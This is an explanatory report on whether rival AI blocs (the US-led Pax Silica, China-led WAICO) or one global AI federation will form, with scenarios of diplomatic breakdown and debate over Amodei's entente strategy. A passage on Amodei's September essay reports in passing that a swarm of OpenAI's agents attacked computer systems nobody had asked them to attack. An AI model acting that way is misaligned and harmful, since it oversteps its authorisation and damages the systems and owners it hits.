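# Rival AI blocs or one global AI federation: which forms, and what survives a diplomatic breakdown

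## What counts as an AI federation, a bloc and a breakdown

States have begun to form groups around artificial intelligence (AI). The United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains, in December 2025, and in July 2026 a group of states founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on China's initiative. Such groups may become two or three rival camps, or one body may include both the United States and China and keep working, at least for some purposes, when relations between them break down. No such body exists as of December 2026, so any claim about how one would fare in a crisis has to rely on reasoning and precedents from other fields.

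"AI federation" here means any standing arrangement in which several sovereign states run or govern at least one AI function together. This is much looser than the ordinary meaning of federation. A federal state such as Germany has a constitution, a common treasury and courts that can overrule its members, and no AI arrangement comes close to that. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored fifteen AI bodies and agreements out of five, with one point each for a published charter, permanent staff, a budget of its own, voting rules and a clear list of members. Only the European Union's AI Act, which is a law, got all five. The Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020, got four, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul got two each. WAICO got one, though it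 was scored the month before its founding, using China's published plans. Pax Silica was not in the sample, but its organisers present its looseness as a strength. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who hosts its summits, called it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to Free Press Journal's *US Launches Pax Silica Initiative To Strengthen Cooperation In AI*.

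### The technology and its names

Compute means the specialised chips, and the data centres around them, that developers need to train and run AI models. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single H100, a chip designed by the American company Nvidia. The world total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and reached 17.1 million units, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

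A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model that qualified a year ago may no longer qualify, so staying at the frontier means repeatedly paying for larger training runs.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training. Anyone with enough hardware can then run or alter the model. A government can stop the next release, but nobody can recall a model that has already been published.

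Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It lets a developer close part of the gap without matching the leader's chips, though how much is hard to say. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that America's advantage in training compute would by itself imply a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation by Chinese laboratories recovers roughly half of that lead (cited in Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*, a market commentary).

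A widely quoted breakdown of AI compute gives the United States about 75%, China 15% and the EU 5%. It comes from *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a plan for mid-sized economies to pool their resources. The US and Chinese figures are from *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, a comparison of large chip clusters as of May 2025 by the research group Epoch AI. The blueprint's chart shows only about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States, China and the rest of the G7 combined, compared with Stanford's 17.1 million, which suggests that the shares describe a small sample of the world's stock.

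Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, made in October 2026, with a broader base: customs records and chip production instead of known clusters. It finds that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, which leaves some 18% for everyone else. The American share also seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that draws on the same Epoch research, puts it at 60 to 63% of each year's new compute between 2022 and 2024, and at 78% in the first half of 2026.

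China's figure is the less certain of the two, partly because "having" compute can mean several things. China's share is smaller still if measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by then, roughly a third of all the compute China had. The share may be larger if measured by use, since, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, cloud services let people use a machine from another country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count everything, including smuggled chips and remote access, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but says this could be off by as much as a factor of ten. The American lead is large on all of these measures,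 but its exact size is too uncertain to base an argument on.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", which affects quotations from American officials. The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, gives the new term the existing legal definition of the old one. It changes no statute and leaves earlier documents as they were, according to *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The order also told the president's science adviser to draft a new definition that Congress could adopt. Outside the US government, "superintelligence" normally means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. So when the State Department describes Pax Silica as its "flagship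 effort on Super Intelligence", it means supply chains for AI in general. The same web page later uses "AI" four times, as Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

### What states might share

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that international bodies could perform, from safety research to the control of chips and data. A shorter list, with incident warning added, is enough for the question of blocs.

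- Model development. Members pay for and build a frontier model together. The attraction is that training costs the same however many people later use the model, so ten states can split one bill. Abecassis and colleagues project that the bill for a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the price of the leading compute cluster from $3 billion to over $20 billion.
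- Control of compute. Members decide together who may buy advanced chips, or keep a common record of where the chips are. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict sales to China of certain AI chips and of the machines that make them.
- Testing and standards. Members agree how to examine a model for dangerous abilities and what it must pass before release. In a stronger version the federation sends its own auditors or issues licences.
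- Incident warning. A member tells the others quickly when an AI system has done serious harm or nearly done so, or when someone has stolen a dangerous model. This takes trained staff, secure lines and an agreed vocabulary, and hardly any compute.
- Access and training for poorer states. Members with models and data centres open them to those without, and help to train engineers. Ho and colleagues warn that the same general-purpose systems can serve harmful ends, which limits how freely anyone will hand them out. Guey and colleagues find this function at the centre of China's plans for WAICO.

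The five do not have to be in one organisation. Ho and colleagues divide their eight functions among four imagined bodies, with precedents as different as the UN's climate panel, its nuclear inspectorate, a vaccine fund and the physics laboratory CERN.

### One federation, two blocs, three blocs or a mixture

A bloc is a group of states whose AI cooperation follows their wider political alignment and which discourages members from joining a rival group. Guey and colleagues sort AI bodies by how they admit members, with some screening for shared values and others taking any sovereign state, but entry rules do not determine whether a body is a bloc. A club of democracies is not a bloc if its members may join any other group, and a body open to the whole world would become one if it punished members for joining another. As an example of such pressure, ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to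 Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reported in August that the State Department had prepared a letter telling 35 governments to choose between the American coalition and Beijing's.

A federation is global if it includes both the United States and China, even if it has only twelve members. A body of 150 states that left out one of them would not qualify. The test is this blunt because more than four-fifths of the compute supplied since 2022 is in those two countries.

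Four outcomes are then possible. In the first, a single global federation handles most of the shared functions and has no serious competitor. In the second, there are two blocs, one around Washington and one around Beijing, and other states join one of them or neither. A third bloc would have to come from the middle powers, states with real economic or technical weight that cannot individually match the United States or China. It would need to do something of its own, such as building a model; neutral states that only buy from both sides would not count.

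The remaining outcome is a mixed order, in which the number of groups differs by function. Both powers might share an incident hotline while two groups impose chip controls on each other, three groups build models, and no one takes responsibility for access for the poorest countries. Political scientists call overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them a "regime complex", and Guey and colleagues apply the term to current AI governance, which has more than a hundred bodies by one count. But those bodies have mostly produced principles and recommendations, and a government can easily endorse several sets of principles at once. Sharing chips with one group and warnings with another is a bigger commitment, and the large number of existing bodies is only weak evidence that states would make it.

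### Three grades of breakdown

A breakdown is a serious worsening of relations between a federation's leading members, which are the United States and China in a global federation and could be the United States and the EU in a bloc. There are three grades of breakdown. In the mildest, ministers and officials suspend talks, as they might in the US–China dialogue on AI, but trade and payments continue. In the second, governments impose broad sanctions that forbid their companies and banks to deal with the other side across whole sectors. American limits on chip sales to China fall short of this because they cover particular goods. The most serious grade is armed conflict. Relations can skip a grade, so a war may begin without earlier sanctions.

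An organisation can survive a breakdown in two senses, which people easily confuse. It survives on paper as long as its treaty is in force and its members have not left. It survives functionally if the shared task still gets done. We can check this by picking something the body delivered before the breakdown and seeing whether it still delivers it, to whom, and how well.

Suppose ten states set up a body that runs an incident hotline and a shared data centre. Its two largest members, Arland and Borena, are rivals. Duty officers in all ten capitals staff the hotline, and each has six hours to pass on news of a serious AI accident. The data centre is in Corvia, a small member. Arland's companies supply its chips and software, Borena pays 30% of its bills, and researchers from all ten states use it. The members' council must unanimously approve every purchase of new chips.

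First, Arland and Borena suspend talks, and the council stops meeting. The hotline still works because a duty officer can answer it without a council vote. The data centre also keeps running, but it can no longer buy chips. If world compute keeps growing 3.3 times a year, a centre that adds nothing will have less than a third of its former share of that compute after one year and about an eleventh after two. Researchers can still log in, but they are gradually losing the ability to do frontier work.

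Arland then imposes broad sanctions that forbid its firms to serve anyone from Borena, and banks stop passing on Borena's payments. The centre's managers in Corvia must either lock out Borena's researchers or lose Arland's spare parts and software updates. They lock the researchers out, and the centre now serves nine states on 70% of its old budget. Whether it has survived depends on its purpose. It still works for the nine states, which could have built it as a bloc, but it has failed as a link between the rivals. The hotline needs no chips and very little money, so it can continue if Arland writes an exemption into its sanctions. Without an exemption, an engineer from Arland who explains to Borena how a faulty model escaped its controls may be committing a crime, so the calls would probably continue but convey less information.

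Finally the two go to war. Corvia closes the data centre, or one of the armies seizes it. The hotline may stay open, and it may matter more than before, since an accident with a military AI system could look like an attack. But Borena's officers must now ask whether each warning is a trick, and Arland's have a reason to hide any accident that would expose a weakness. The hotline has survived only if true warnings still arrive in time and someone acts on them. Throughout, no member has given notice to leave, the treaty has stayed in force, and on paper the organisation is unchanged since the ten states signed it.

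## The view that two rival AI blocs are forming

On one view, two rival AI blocs are already forming. The United States and China each lead an AI group with its own founding text and members. Only one state is known to belong to both groups, and American officials have drafted a letter telling their partners to choose between the two. Guey and colleagues describe AI governance as gaining a second centre of gravity, and much of what governments did between December 2025 and November 2026 fits that description.

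### The American coalition

The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a US technology policy think tank. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the Washington launch but did not sign, according to *Pax Silica* by KBS World, part of South Korea's public broadcaster. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, attended as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*.

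The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about 500 words long and commits its signatories to nothing specific, using verbs such as "encourage", "support" and "seek". They want to build supply chains together, from minerals and energy to chips and software, tighten their checks on investment, and cooperate in enforcing their separate national rules on sensitive technology. The declaration does not mention China, but its signatories object to overcapacity, dumping and "non-market practices", complaints that Western governments usually make about China.

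*Pax Silica*, a sceptical analysis from Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, describes the Pax Silica Declaration as a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies and works mainly as a signal to the rest of the world. Someone who believes two blocs are forming can accept this, because the analysis also lists what the United States had already built with its allies, including export rules aligned with those of Japan and the Netherlands, industrial pacts with Taiwan and South Korea, and several mining agreements. The Declaration would then give a new name to a bloc that already existed in practice, and the weakness of its text would matter less.

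The coalition grew quickly. India was not at the launch but signed in February 2026, on the last day of an AI summit in New Delhi. That was sooner than Bhandari (2026), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, had thought likely. Ten more countries signed in a single week in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The European Commission signed on behalf of the EU on 25 June, according to its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Germany and the Netherlands had also joined by then. By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories.

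A larger group of 35 countries has signed the AI Opportunity Statement, a separate text from June. According to MLex's summary, the signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, and to wider access to the technology. The statement requires even less of them than the Declaration does.

On 15 November 2026 ten participants went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which Tulsa Today printed in full. They agreed on what they mean to protect together. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage, or economic leverage over the signatories. "Critical infrastructure" covers the ports, networks and energy systems on which AI supply chains depend. Such definitions have a practical use, because ten governments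 cannot enforce export rules together until they agree on what the rules should cover. The signatories also resolved to set up working groups and proposed five:

- policies that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in key industries
- supply-chain cooperation
- "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI itself

The groups were still only proposals three days later, when WAM, the Emirati state news agency, described the meeting in *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). Officials had discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months.

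Fewer participants signed than a bloc's leader would want. All seven founders signed, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan did not. If the August count of 25 participants still holds, about fifteen have not signed. It is unclear whether they declined, were not invited or will sign later. For chips, the most important absence is the Netherlands, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones.

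Neither the US nor China accepts the word "bloc" for its own group. When Pax Silica launched, the State Department said it was not meant to isolate any one country. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive groupings. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports both statements, and also that American and Chinese officials were preparing to talk about AI safety that week.

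### The organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the signatories. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no member of the G7 or the EU signed, but warns Western readers against dismissing the body as theatre.

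Eight more states signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (CCTV News, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a total of 38 by 19 August. The total was still 38 on 9 November, according to China's foreign ministry.

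The founders' stated principles are respect for the UN Charter, "extensive consultation", joint contribution, shared benefit and a people-centred approach. Membership does not depend on a country's political system or values, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The organisation is to work on AI "exclusively for civilian purposes", according to the Kazakh government's summary of the draft agreement, printed in Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. The Russian government says the organisation's main functions are aligning technical standards, making AI systems work together and encouraging open-source software, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*.

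None of this includes a power to inspect, license or punish. The official summaries also don't mention a budget or voting rules, so it is unclear who will pay for WAICO and whether China could be outvoted in it. The clearest promise of resources was President Xi Jinping's offer to developing countries of 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, or 1,000 a year. If all of them went to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year.

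Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO has a treaty that governments must ratify. China's National People's Congress Standing Committee approved it on 6 November in *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first to ratify, Cao and Sun (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* for the state news agency Xinhua. He also described the organisation as one that China was still setting up. Russia's prime minister signed a decree accepting the agreement later that month, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, dated 18 November.

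As of early December, it is unconfirmed whether the agreement has entered into force. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, an article on the Russian accounting site Klerk.ru, gives the date as 26 November. But it gives the same date for Russia's decree, and probably confuses the two. Russian government decrees commonly take effect seven days after publication, which gives 26 November when counted from 18 November. The decree also required Russia's foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the official record of acceptances. A treaty like this one normally needs a minimum number of acceptances to enter into force, and China and Russia are only two of 38.

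WAICO's members held their first meeting in Beijing in November, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics. An Iranian diplomat also condemned the American and Israeli use of AI in the war against Iran, according to Tehran Times. If such speeches became common, WAICO would look more like an anti-American bloc, despite the language on openness in its founding agreement. So far this is one speech, by a diplomat whose country had recently been at war with the United States.

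### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

Both founding texts allow members to join other groups. The best evidence that the US government wants to change this is a letter, though it may never have sent it.

Reuters reported on 14 August that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the main passages. The letter says that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and describes signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that is more than a "membership subscription". It implies that no country can belong to both Pax Silica and the Chinese group, although it never names China.

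Accounts differ on whether the letter was sent, sometimes within one article. Stanciuc refers to the 35 countries "now receiving the letter", but also says that the draft was undated and that Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change. Five days after the Reuters story, Stanciuc still described the letter as being drafted. The State Department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". This evidence supports the existence of a draft, but it is unknown whether any government received the letter, and it would be a mistake to treat it as American policy.

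Kazakhstan prompted the alarm. It has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, and in June it became the first Central Asian country in Pax Silica. Zhaslan Madiyev, its deputy prime minister and minister for AI, also signed the AI Opportunity document in Washington, according to Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026). Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, according to BAQ.KZ's *Казахстан присоединился к созданию Всемирной организации по ИИ*. The Kazakh government had opened the draft agreement for public comment until 15 July, the day before the signing. On 17 July President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference and said that WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*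 (2026).

Kazakhstan said it joined WAICO to share in other countries' experience and narrow its technology gap. Pax Silica offers it investment and buyers for its minerals. Kazakhstan borders China and has interest from American investors, so its government has little reason to see the two groups as alternatives.

The evidence of what Kazakhstan did next is indirect. China counted 38 founding members in both August and November, so Kazakhstan has probably not withdrawn its signature, unless another state replaced it. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration. That could be a sign of American displeasure, but the EU, which had not joined WAICO, did not sign either. Kazakhstan most likely still belongs to both groups and has faced no visible penalty for it.

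So far, only one country is known to be in both Pax Silica and WAICO, which is fair evidence for the view that two blocs are forming. If Pax Silica's 25 participants and WAICO's 38 had each been drawn at random from the UN's 193 members, about five countries would be in both. The gap is suggestive, but it could exist without a ban on joining both. Pax Silica looks for countries with chip factories, capital or minerals, while WAICO appeals to countries that want training and access, so rich and poor countries would sort themselves into different groups even if nobody discouraged them from joining both.

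Countries' choice of AI group follows their wider political alignment less closely than one might expect. Vietnam and Brunei signed the WAICO agreement even though their claims in the South China Sea compete with China's. India belongs to BRICS with China and Russia, but it is also in Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration. These cases do not fit the definition of a bloc used here, which requires AI membership to follow political alignment.

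### What the two groups would share

Two groups are rivals for members only if they offer roughly the same thing. Comparing them on the five functions from the previous section is one way to check whether they do.

| Function | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Model development | Frontier models are on a list of fields for partnership; no joint model | No joint model |
| Control of compute | Cooperation in enforcing each member's own rules | None |
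| Testing and standards | A proposed working group on security and resilience | Aligning technical standards |
| Incident warning | None | None |
| Access and training | A promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access | The main purpose |

The entries hardly overlap. Pax Silica deals mainly with who supplies the parts of the AI industry and who may buy them, while WAICO deals mainly with how poorer countries can use AI and have a say in its rules. The only row with real competition is access, where the AI Opportunity Statement and WAICO make similar offers to similar countries. Standards could become another if Pax Silica's security working group begins to write them.

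Neither group pools models. In June 2026, the same month Pax Silica's partners came to Washington to sign, the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). The order made no exception for citizens of Pax Silica countries. Asked about it by reporters, a State Department representative said that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible, and that the coalition was built on this understanding. Membership therefore did not guarantee that a Japanese or British company could keep using an American product.

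Both AI groups also leave out military systems, so they are not themselves alliances. The San Francisco signatories mention military advantage only to explain which technologies they want to keep from others, and WAICO's agreement excludes military work altogether. Members can still cooperate on military AI elsewhere. The United States has defence treaties with several Pax Silica countries, and those treaties would matter far more in a war than either AI group.

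An American official could answer that countries should have to choose one group even if the groups do different things, because a member of both might pass restricted chips or knowledge to China, or sell its minerals to whichever side pressed harder. As Stanciuc points out, China has already used its near-monopolies in minerals to retaliate during the tariff war, so Washington has reason to worry about a hedging supplier. But WAICO membership is a poor guide to these risks. Chips leak through traders and data centres, and countries apply pressure through trade. Japan, South Korea and Australia all trade more with China than with any other country, and nobody has proposed expelling them. To prevent leaks, Washington would do better to check what a country does with restricted goods than which declarations its ministers have signed.

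### Two poles on a map of institutions

The most systematic attempt to place WAICO is the June 2026 study by Guey and colleagues. Besides scoring how formally the fifteen bodies and agreements are organised, they coded each from its own founding documents in two further ways. Breadth runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. Orientation combines five scores, each of them 0, 0.5 or 1 according to how much emphasis the document puts on a theme:

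orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO gets +2 for orientation and 1 for breadth. On orientation, the EU's AI Act gets −2, and the G7's code of conduct and the Council of Europe's AI convention each get −1.5. The UN's AI dialogue and scientific panel are open to all states but get 0 because they pair development with human rights. The BRICS statement on AI gets +2, like WAICO, but comes from a smaller group. The only other text in WAICO's corner of the map is an initiative that China itself launched in 2023. Guey and colleagues conclude that no established organisation combined open membership, no values requirement and a focus on development, and that WAICO is built to fill this gap.

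The scale makes the gap look a little clearer than it is. Three themes add to the score and two subtract from it, so a document that gave full weight to all five would get +1 rather than 0. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which is open to every state, gets exactly +1. The description of WAICO's corner as "nearly empty" therefore depends on counting UNESCO's recommendation as near the centre and China's 2023 initiative, half a point further along, as in the corner. The scores are also judgements, and the study did not test whether a second group of readers would reach the same ones. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. All the study's data are public, so anyone who doubts a score can change it and redraw the map.

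A larger problem for the two-bloc view is that the study's map leaves out Pax Silica. The pole opposite WAICO consists of texts about rights and safety, most of them from Europe, the G7 and the earlier AI summits. The American government now asks its partners to put growth ahead of strict regulation, so the AI Opportunity Statement might well fall closer to WAICO on this scale than to the EU's AI Act. The study gives good evidence that China has built something unlike the older Western bodies, but none of a division between a Chinese camp and an American one. It also suggests that Washington and Brussels are far apart on what AI cooperation is for.

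Guey and colleagues made three predictions before WAICO existed, which can be roughly checked against its first months. They correctly expected its members to be mainly developing countries from outside the Western-led bodies. They expected no political test for entry, and the agreement appears to contain none. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, which has 46 member countries and the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The full list of first signatories in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, from the car and technology site Supercar Blondie, includes three countries that had already joined the partnership: Brazil, Senegal and Serbia. That is little overlap, about a tenth of the founders, but those three governments evidently saw no contradiction in joining both.

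The authors consider three roles for WAICO: a competitor to the Western clubs, a complement to the UN, and a place where developing countries work out common positions before taking them to larger forums. They think the evidence best fits the third role, and they do not predict a rival bloc.

### What would show that two exclusive blocs exist

By the definition used here, Pax Silica and WAICO could become blocs but have not yet done so. More members or declarations would not change this, but a penalty for joining the other group would be evidence of a bloc. For example, Pax Silica would have become exclusive if the United States refused a country a chip licence or an investment and said it did so because the country had joined WAICO. An official letter using the August draft's wording would be a weaker sign, and a clause in the rules of the proposed working groups would be a stronger one.

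Two blocs would form only if China made its group exclusive too. For now, China has an interest in keeping WAICO open, because it can then recruit countries from the American side and present Washington as the one dividing the world. A rule barring WAICO members from Pax Silica, or Chinese pressure on Kazakhstan to leave Pax Silica, would be a change of course. Without such a change, the more likely result is one exclusive group and one open group, with China not objecting to countries that join both.

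A bloc can also penalise a member for leaving only if it has a benefit to withhold. A member will think hard before joining a rival if it would lose cheap access to frontier models, a guaranteed supply of chips or a share in a common data centre, but not if it would lose only a seat at a yearly meeting. The next things to check are therefore whether Pax Silica's working groups deliver any such benefit by mid-2027, whether WAICO publishes a budget, and whether either bloc gives its members better terms than outsiders.

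Kazakhstan will probably provide the earliest test of whether a country can belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica. It has signed the WAICO agreement but, like most of the 38 signatories, is not yet known to have ratified it. If it ratifies and American investment in its minerals continues, double membership is possible even for a country that Washington has singled out. If it lets the agreement lapse, or ratifies and then loses its place in Pax Silica, other governments will conclude that they cannot belong to both, and Indonesia, Brazil and Vietnam will have to weigh their access to American chips against their WAICO membership.

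## The case for one leading coalition or a balance of deterrence

Some people who expect rival blocs also prefer them to a global body. One camp wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI and then offer everyone else a share on its terms. Another thinks neither side will let the other get far ahead, and relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain both.

### The entente strategy

The best-known version of the argument for a leading coalition is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. He calls the approach an "entente strategy", after a then forthcoming paper by the think tank RAND. Democracies would secure the chip supply chain, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines from their adversaries.

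A clear advantage in AI, even a temporary one, would give the coalition military superiority. It would also let the coalition offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more states accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition than fighting a superior opponent. Amodei calls the outcome he hopes for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved.

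The result would be a single bloc that keeps growing. Even China might eventually join, which would make the bloc a global federation as defined here, but on terms China had no part in writing.

This works only if four premises are true: the coalition can gain a lead, the lead lasts long enough to matter, the rival does not attack while it is falling behind, and the coalition shares the benefits as promised. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%.

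### How long a lead would last

The American advantage in compute makes a lead plausible. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and puts China several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity. He doesn't think export controls can hold China back for more than a few years, because it will eventually make its own frontier chips, but he expects the critical period to fall within those years. He also thinks the lead could be self-reinforcing, since each generation of AI can help design the next.

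The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Chinese models are often cheaper and by some measures just as capable, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). It's unclear what a small lead in models is worth. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage becomes military domination, and why it should outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals and engineering talent. Amodei's answer is that the advantage would be much more than marginal, because a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would speed up weapons research, cyberattacks and strategy all at once. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI becomes that capable, but otherwise factories and energy will count for more.

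In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei made the premise harder to satisfy by asking the leader to slow down. He did so because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

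But the United States may not be far enough ahead to delay for a year or two. By the Institute for Progress estimate mentioned earlier, its lead is only six or seven months after accounting for distillation. A delay would shrink that lead by somewhat less than the length of the delay, because laboratories that learn from American models would slow down too. Still, the coalition would have to widen its lead before it could safely delay that long, or persuade China to slow down as well.

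Amodei now wants to combine restrictions with coordination. He supports tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The last of his three steps is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. This is a change from January, when he described himself as a sceptic about most international cooperation on AI and saw some chance of global restraint only on biological weapons. By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was recommending that the United States pursue coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. He also welcomed a US–China hotline for AI incidents. He still rejects a pause, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

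Others treat the lead as a means to an agreement. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the lead to buy time and give Washington more leverage in negotiations. They also recommend developing verification technology so that governments that distrust each other could make a deal. On this view, a leading coalition could be a step toward a global arrangement, if the leader still wants to bargain once it is ahead.

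The US government wants to lead in AI but does not want to slow it down. In September President Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead. Washington also has not always protected its lead as Amodei would like. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) describes a deal that let Nvidia resume sales of its H20, a limited version of its advanced chips, to China in return for giving the US government 15% of the revenue. Amodei likens selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Pax Silica is not an entente in his sense, since it includes monarchies such as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

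### Would the leader share?

The offer to share has to convince friendly countries that their access will continue once the coalition no longer needs their support. The American order of June 2026 against foreign users of Anthropic's newest models gave them reason to doubt this, because it showed how easily a government can withdraw access that its own companies provide.

China would need much stronger assurances, because it would have to give up competing and then trust a militarily superior coalition to keep supplying it. No outside body could enforce the bargain. Amodei also wants democracies' intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and hopes that uncensored AI will help dissidents undermine repressive governments. The Chinese Communist Party might reasonably conclude that it would lose power by accepting the offer, and so turn it down.

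KPBS reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Amodei of "fearmongering" and that the state-run Global Times called his September essay a Cold War playbook. China Daily, another state newspaper, objected that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. These statements are weak evidence of what Beijing would do if it fell behind, because it has good reason to sound defiant before then. But Amodei's plan depends on China eventually changing its mind, and nothing so far suggests that it will.

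### Tegmark's reply

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, thinks the coalition would lose even if it won the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this contest a "suicide race" because both sides would lose massively as soon as either built an AGI it couldn't control. He also argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

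Tegmark proposes that countries instead develop "tool AI", controllable systems that help with specific goals. Each government would set binding safety standards for its own companies, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. Regulators expect a jet engine to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour, and AGI developers would have to offer a similar quantitative guarantee. Nobody can do so yet, so AGI would have to wait, perhaps for a couple of decades.

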